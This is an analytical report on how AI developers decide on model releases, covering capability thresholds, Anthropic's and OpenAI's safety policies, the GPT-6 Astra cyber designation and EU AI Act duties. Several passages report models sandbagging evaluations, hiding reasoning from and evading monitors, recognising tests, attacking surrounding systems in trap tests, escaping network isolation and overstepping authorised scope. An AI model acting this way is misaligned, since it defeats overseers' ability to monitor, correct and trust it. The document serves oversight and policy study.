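
Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and did best in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling.

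The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

Whether a model has reached a threshold worded as "uplift to novices" depends on how much uplift is required. If any improvement counts, the models of mid-2025 probably reached it, since Hong and colleagues put the chance of a positive effect on a typical task at about 85%. If the threshold requires a doubling, the trial is inconclusive. If it requires a tenfold increase, the trial is good evidence that these models didn't reach it, at least in tasks like these. A developer that hasn't specified the amount could cite the same trial as evidence that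 its model reached the threshold or that it didn't.

The trial also covers only part of the path to a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly, integrate the steps into one project or spread anything. In other ways they had a harder time than a real attacker would. They couldn't study at home, and they had eight weeks, while the attacker in the Carnegie Endowment's example has six months. They also weren't especially skilled with AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

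*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on computers. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The two studies measured different things, so the 4.2 and 1.4 figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a developer who relied on computer-based tasks could greatly overestimate how much its model helps at the laboratory bench. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were leaving much of the models' ability unused, though this may change.

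Trials like these are slow. When Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which came several models after the ones they tested. Anthropic, which has supported a laboratory trial, complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

Developers have to decide before evidence of this quality exists. In two prominent cases in 2025, they applied the stronger safeguards on the assumption that a model might have reached the threshold.

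Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic explained that a model needed the higher level if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe before using the lower level.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 even though it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold not to need these protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic said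 it might remove the protections if further testing showed that they were unnecessary. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, which had also improved but which it judged was not near the threshold.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started preparing after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need the protections. It also wanted practice in running them.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. The test results were mixed. On one set of questions about laboratory protocols, the model scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On another, about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat four-fifths of PhD experts but not their consensus answer. Seven specialists who spent three to five hours each with the model thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay a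 semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI treated the model as High, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small increases could together bring a model to that level. This approach avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before.

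Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI soon treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way for the same reason. In August 2026 it acted again because it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached a threshold.

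### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The rule is harder to apply when a developer runs out of tests, as Anthropic did with its lower threshold for AI research. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests meant to show that it couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff. The company called judgments of this kind "difficult and subjective".

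The survey asked whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven people thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it gave the final count as none out of 16.

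METR, an outside reviewer, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would still have been none out of 16 if everyone had put the chance at 40%. Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question afterwards. METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

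METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. In the same survey, the median respondent thought that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. METR points out that such estimates are unreliable, but they give little reason to be confident that the risk is low.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is valuable, but it can't inform the decision to release a model because it comes only after the release. The review was also not fully independent, since Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it removed nothing.

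Anthropic didn't rely only on the survey, since it had already promised a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 whether or not the model had reached the threshold. Committing to the report either way is probably the best response to a threshold that nobody can test.

### False alarms and misses

How much doubt should be enough to trigger safeguards depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the chance that a model has the capability, F the cost of applying safeguards it doesn't need, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole of M, a developer should apply them when

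p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that a model has reached the threshold is above about 5%. In the invented example, it would add them to the flagged models, at 43%, and release the unflagged ones, at 3%, without them. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 2%, and even the unflagged models need extra safeguards. The test then can't change the decision, and the developer might as well add safeguards to every model until it has a better test. A survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance doesn't help in either case, because both cutoffs fall within that range.

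The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2025 would have done fairly little harm if the models had turned out not to need them. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate questions and to add a "moderate" amount of computing, but it could exempt vetted users and switch the protections off later. Leaving a dangerous model without safeguards could have led to a pandemic. It's hard to imagine reasonable figures on which it would have been better to wait for proof that a model had reached the threshold.

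The balance changes when the developer is required to halt development. If a halt cost 100 times as much as the classifiers, and a miss 50 times as much, the developer should halt only above a 67% chance. Fifty may well be far too low for a catastrophe, but a company that would lose customers to its rivals by halting has a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

A precautionary judgment is also less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act. In February 2026, it wrote that its models had passed the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic could still apply safeguards to its own models, but it couldn't make a convincing case that everyone else should do the same.

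The same month, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for helping state weapons programmes, while admitting to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether it could rule the threshold out. It had some evidence, including the critical errors in the virology trial. But the decision departed somewhat from its own precedent, since in May 2025 doubt about the lower threshold had been enough to bring in stronger protections. The difference may be partly that the ASL-3 protections were ready in 2025, whereas Anthropic had left the ASL-4 protections largely undefined. Soon after the Opus 4.6 decision, it said that one company might find the strongest measures impossible to put in place alone.

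## Deciding on release once a threshold is reached

A developer that treats a model as past a threshold can release it to everyone with safeguards, limit its most dangerous abilities to vetted users, delay release until better safeguards are ready, keep it inside the company, or stop developing it. These choices address different risks. Limiting access helps when filters are unreliable, because the developer then relies partly on knowing its users. Keeping a model inside the company protects against misuse by outside users, but not against theft of the weights or unauthorized actions by the model on the company's own network.

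OpenAI wants its internal advisers to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so a halt is the last resort for most models. At the Critical level, however, OpenAI has promised to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### How much risk may remain

OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to that harm and match each one with safeguards. They then decide how well those safeguards have to work and how to measure them. For malicious users, for example, staff can argue that users won't get the model to help, that monitors will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access are trustworthy.

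The procedure is sensible, but the framework gives no figure for how well any safeguard must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI had generally not specified the level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed its steps but not whether the result was good enough.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It could therefore reach different decisions about two models with the same remaining risk if one is much more useful. Weighing the benefits openly is honest because every release accepts some risk, but Anthropic estimates those benefits itself and earns revenue from the release. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet a stricter standard. It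 should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the weights.

Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's critical levels, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. EU rules also allow developers to proceed only if that risk is acceptable.

### Who signs off

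At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

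At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because these reports come out every three to six months rather than with every model, the officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions.

In both companies, then, the person most responsible for commercial success has the main say on safety. The boards could correct a bad decision, but they would have to act against their chief executive, probably at short notice.

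Outside assessors have gained access to OpenAI's models but cannot veto a release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's models and monitoring from the inside. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they will get less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six has four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors are starting with training and internal use, so their work will do more to inform the public than to decide any particular release.

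### What a safety case adds

Test results show what a model did under certain conditions. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how those results support a conclusion about risk, so that readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on.

When a developer sets out the claims behind a safety conclusion, people can find problems that a list of test scores would not reveal. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to attack hospitals because the model refuses nearly all such requests, a monitor catches the rest within an hour, and banned users can't come back. If a tester shows that a banned user can open a new account in ten minutes, the third claim fails and everyone can see what the developer has to fix. A reader may also notice that the same trick defeats both the refusals and the monitor.

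OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models behave in complex ways at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to bring safety cases up to the standards of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI published these guidelines 25 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level.

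### GPT-6 Astra

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so when it found it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent |
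| 18 August | Announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its cyber abilities |

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back larger runs, which were for Astra's successors, for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the largest run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new framework. OpenAI restarted the run with new security requirements but without publishing a new framework.

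It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. On 7 August it hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical, so a partial pause was arguably enough. When it made that classification on 1 September, it explained in the same post what safeguards at that level must achieve and said Astra's were good enough. This probably satisfies the wording of the framework. But outsiders had no chance to examine the standard before OpenAI applied it, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

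OpenAI based the Critical designation on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In assessments led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

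This is strong evidence of skill, but the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and these examples cover only a few kinds of software. Later outside tests also suggest that the designation was cautious. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an evaluation of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the security firm Irregular. The newer model exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model in the evaluation successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. If OpenAI applied the Critical label a little early, that is better than applying it too late.

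OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, used classifiers to detect misuse, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Another system checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops a task if it detects unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the restriction would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The monitors could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. The access limit is probably the most valuable safeguard against misuse, because it relies on who the user is as well as on what the model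 refuses.

### Whether the risk was "sufficiently minimized"

Most of the public evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is more capable at hacking. If each successful request to Astra enabled five times as much damage, the total risk would be about the same as before. OpenAI's standard concerns the risk that remains, so a better refusal rate alone can't show that a model meets it.

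An attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards might block the answer or close the account. The most useful figure would be how often a determined attacker gets past all the safeguards together, but OpenAI didn't give it in its announcements of 1 and 3 September.

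To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 tests without a failure. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, and thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of when it was being evaluated, sometimes without showing it.

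The most worrying evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this largely under instruction, and that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI was relying on this monitoring to catch a misaligned model, and the monitoring had become less reliable as the model became more dangerous.

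The new safeguards probably reduced the risk from Astra considerably, but the evidence doesn't establish that the remaining risk was small. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the company that wanted to release the model.

Later events have given more reason to doubt OpenAI's control over models in training. On 20 September, according to IThome, a Chinese technology site, a research model used a configuration flaw to get around its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. About three weeks earlier, it had restarted its large training run because new safety and security requirements were in place. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation concerns the company's conduct more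 than the release of Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, also at Critical. It tightened the default limits on cyber help, which made the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, as Infobae reports. The new model was also easier to jailbreak in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests probably become more misleading as models improve. This is hard to prove but plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

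### When rivals already offer the capability

A developer could defend a release by pointing to its rivals, though OpenAI did not do so for Astra in these announcements. The argument has some force. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year without AI and 300 once one capable, poorly protected model is available. A second, similar model might add only ten more, because most criminals who want such help already have it. The second developer can then argue that withholding its model would prevent ten attacks a year rather than 200, and would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

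But every developer can make this argument. If three companies offer equivalent models, one company withdrawing its model would prevent about ten attacks, while all three withdrawing could prevent more than 200. Each company is right that withdrawing alone would make little difference, but if all three act on this, the attacks they could have prevented together still happen.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

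In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who both saw this as part of a race to the bottom. The conditions make the clause safer than that criticism suggests. If two companies each had to remain more protective than the other, they couldn't take turns lowering their standards. But a careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts and a reckless rival's stopped 60%, the requirement to remain more protective would allow OpenAI to drop to 61%, and only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent this.

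Rivals can influence OpenAI's decision even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it applies the ordinary test. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when this changes the result. Google's decisions can also depend on rivals' models.

Anthropic has attached more conditions to the argument. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a useful check, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority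 it limits, makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy and may therefore decide whether the rule applies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to present its policy as a promise that did not depend on anyone else. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

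A footnote made the promise weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed the starting point. Anthropic had previously started from strong future safeguards that it could lower if others didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to go further mainly if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The current version contains two commitments to delay:

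- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Both apply only to models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Neither covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it.

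thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to keep the promise and use the footnote when the time comes. They are right that honesty is preferable, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint. Anthropic put the promise in its opening summary and the exception in a footnote, and according to Williams and Freund it failed to correct people who took the promise as binding.

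### Whether one company should pause

Anthropic says it made the change because a developer that pauses alone may let the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This could well happen, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably do see themselves that way.

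Williams and Freund reply that a pause could also push governments and rivals to act, because it costs the company money and is therefore a credible sign that the company takes the danger seriously. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release anyway would not have the same effect.

The length of the pause matters as well. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. In 2026 both companies slowed down without an agreement that bound the others. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said its decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. These cases show that a leading developer can manage a short pause, but they provide little evidence about a year-long pause, which is closer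 to what Anthropic was worried about.

OpenAI complained that its own pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. Such standards would address the problem directly, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

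### Models held back without a threshold

Two decisions in 2026 did not depend on a model crossing a listed threshold. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. The obvious concern with such a model is cyberattack, because Anterola and colleagues expected unrestricted public access to its abilities to cause damage. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required the restriction. According to Williams and Freund, the policy had never made cyber operations a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment", and version 3.0 had removed that status two months before the release.

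Anthropic could restrict the model anyway because its policy sets only a minimum, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the restriction from that policy. A less cautious rival with an identical policy could release a similar model to everyone and still comply.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because ability doesn't seem to have been the main problem. OpenAI says it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both were at Critical, so a model's level of cyber ability can't explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

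A developer needs strong safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, but whether those safeguards work depends partly on how the model behaves. Under OpenAI's framework, staff can cite a model's reliable obedience to instructions as a safeguard against misalignment. They cannot make that argument for a model that oversteps its instructions, and OpenAI can withhold the model for that reason, however capable it is. However, the framework sets no limit on how often a model may overstep.

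Such a limit would have to account for scale. A model that exceeded its permissions in one task out of 100,000 would seem very reliable, but at ten million tasks a day it would do so 100 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model can do and what it has access to, so a limit on behaviour would have to be stricter for a more capable model. It would also be harder to test than a limit on ability, because a model that recognises a test of obedience can obey just for the test, whereas it can't pass a hacking test without being able to hack.

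## What EU law fixes and what it leaves to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions under their own policies, which they can change. In the European Union they also have legal duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Act determines which models need a risk assessment, and a voluntary code of practice names four risks that the assessment must cover. Neither text sets the level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

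### Which models the law covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm can be actual or reasonably foreseeable.
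- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from one model to the hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

EU law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as AI improves. If every mid-sized model could one day guide a novice to a working pathogen, the danger would be greater than when only two or three models could, but a literal reader could argue that the risk was no longer specific to the most advanced models. Developers have the same problem of a shifting baseline when they compare each model only with the previous one.

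A model enters the regulated class under the European Commission's *Article 51* if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

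Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists what the Act requires the Commission to consider before it designates a model, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output it handles. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users, and access to tools. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations if it had 200 million users and could operate their email and bank accounts.

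A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission rejects an argument that isn't sufficiently substantiated, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to prove what, since a developer above it must show that its model doesn't belong in the class, while the Commission usually has to act first on a model below it.

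### Training compute as the trigger

The best argument for the compute trigger is that it only determines who must assess a model, not whether the model is safe to release. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so they can plan for their duties. A capability trigger would require testing every model to find out which ones the duties cover. Errors are also fairly easy to correct, because a developer can contest the presumption for a harmless large model and the Commission can designate a dangerous small one.

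The threshold also leaves out most small developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros in late 2024.

According to a passage of the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. But compute is a weak predictor, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, partly because better algorithms need less of it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, a ninth of the Act's threshold, to match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years earlier. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains from more time to reason when people use it.

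The 10^25 threshold may also cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement, published with the code, by the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Digital-Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights are public, had already used about 3.8 × 10^25.

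These two complaints call for opposite corrections, so no single figure can address both. The Commission should raise the figure as developers use more computation if it wants to single out the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improve if it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the figure, while the risk of a biological attack is a reason to lower it.

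Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As far as public records show, it hasn't done so yet. The Commission's text of the article, which includes the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that those amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

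The drafting experts suggested several alternatives to a simple increase, including a fast procedure for contesting the presumption and thresholds that take account of capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines reach, or how widely people use a model. Reach would suit harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation, but would be a poor criterion for biological weapons, because one user may be enough to cause harm.

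### From a legal duty to a voluntary code

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 gives its developer four extra duties. In the wording that Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official text, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from the model's development, release or use;
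- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The important word in Article 55 for a release decision is "mitigate", but the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. In the ordinary sense of the word, a safeguard mitigates a risk whether it cuts the risk by a tenth or nearly eliminates it.

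The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while developers that don't sign have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

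The Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows a harmonised European standard that covers the duty, but it does not extend this presumption to developers that follow the Code. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that the Commission has confirmed the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and names Anthropic among the signatories. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model in the class.

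### The four mandatory risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- *CBRN weapons*, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The risk includes making attacks much easier or much more damaging, and it also covers accidents.
- *Loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
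- *Harmful manipulation*, which is the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track nuclear weapons or manipulation, and it requires a risk to be measurable before it goes on the list. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory must first accept that a risk belongs on the list and then find a way to measure it.

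Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They compile possible risks from incidents, research, their own models and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each risk, they examine what could cause it and whether it meets the legal definition of systemic risk. They also consider how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms, and how hard it would be to reverse.

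The Code's examples of risks to consider include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. These correspond closely to the suicides, job losses and seizures of power that OpenAI's five criteria tend to exclude. A signatory must consider these risks but may conclude that they don't qualify. It could argue that suicides linked to chatbots aren't specific to the most advanced models, because a much weaker chatbot can also give a desperate person terrible advice.

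One of the main disputes in the drafting was over which risks developers must assess. The November 2024 first draft also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was among the risks that developers only had to consider. Fundamental-rights groups objected that this made the protection of rights optional, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. Industry associations wanted a narrow list and complained that the drafts added duties the Act didn't contain, such as mandatory outside testing.

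Both sides could cite the definition. A weak model that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a strong one, which supports the industry's view that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. But weak models can also write propaganda, and manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. Treating the two risks differently seems to depend partly on a judgment about which harms get much worse as models improve.

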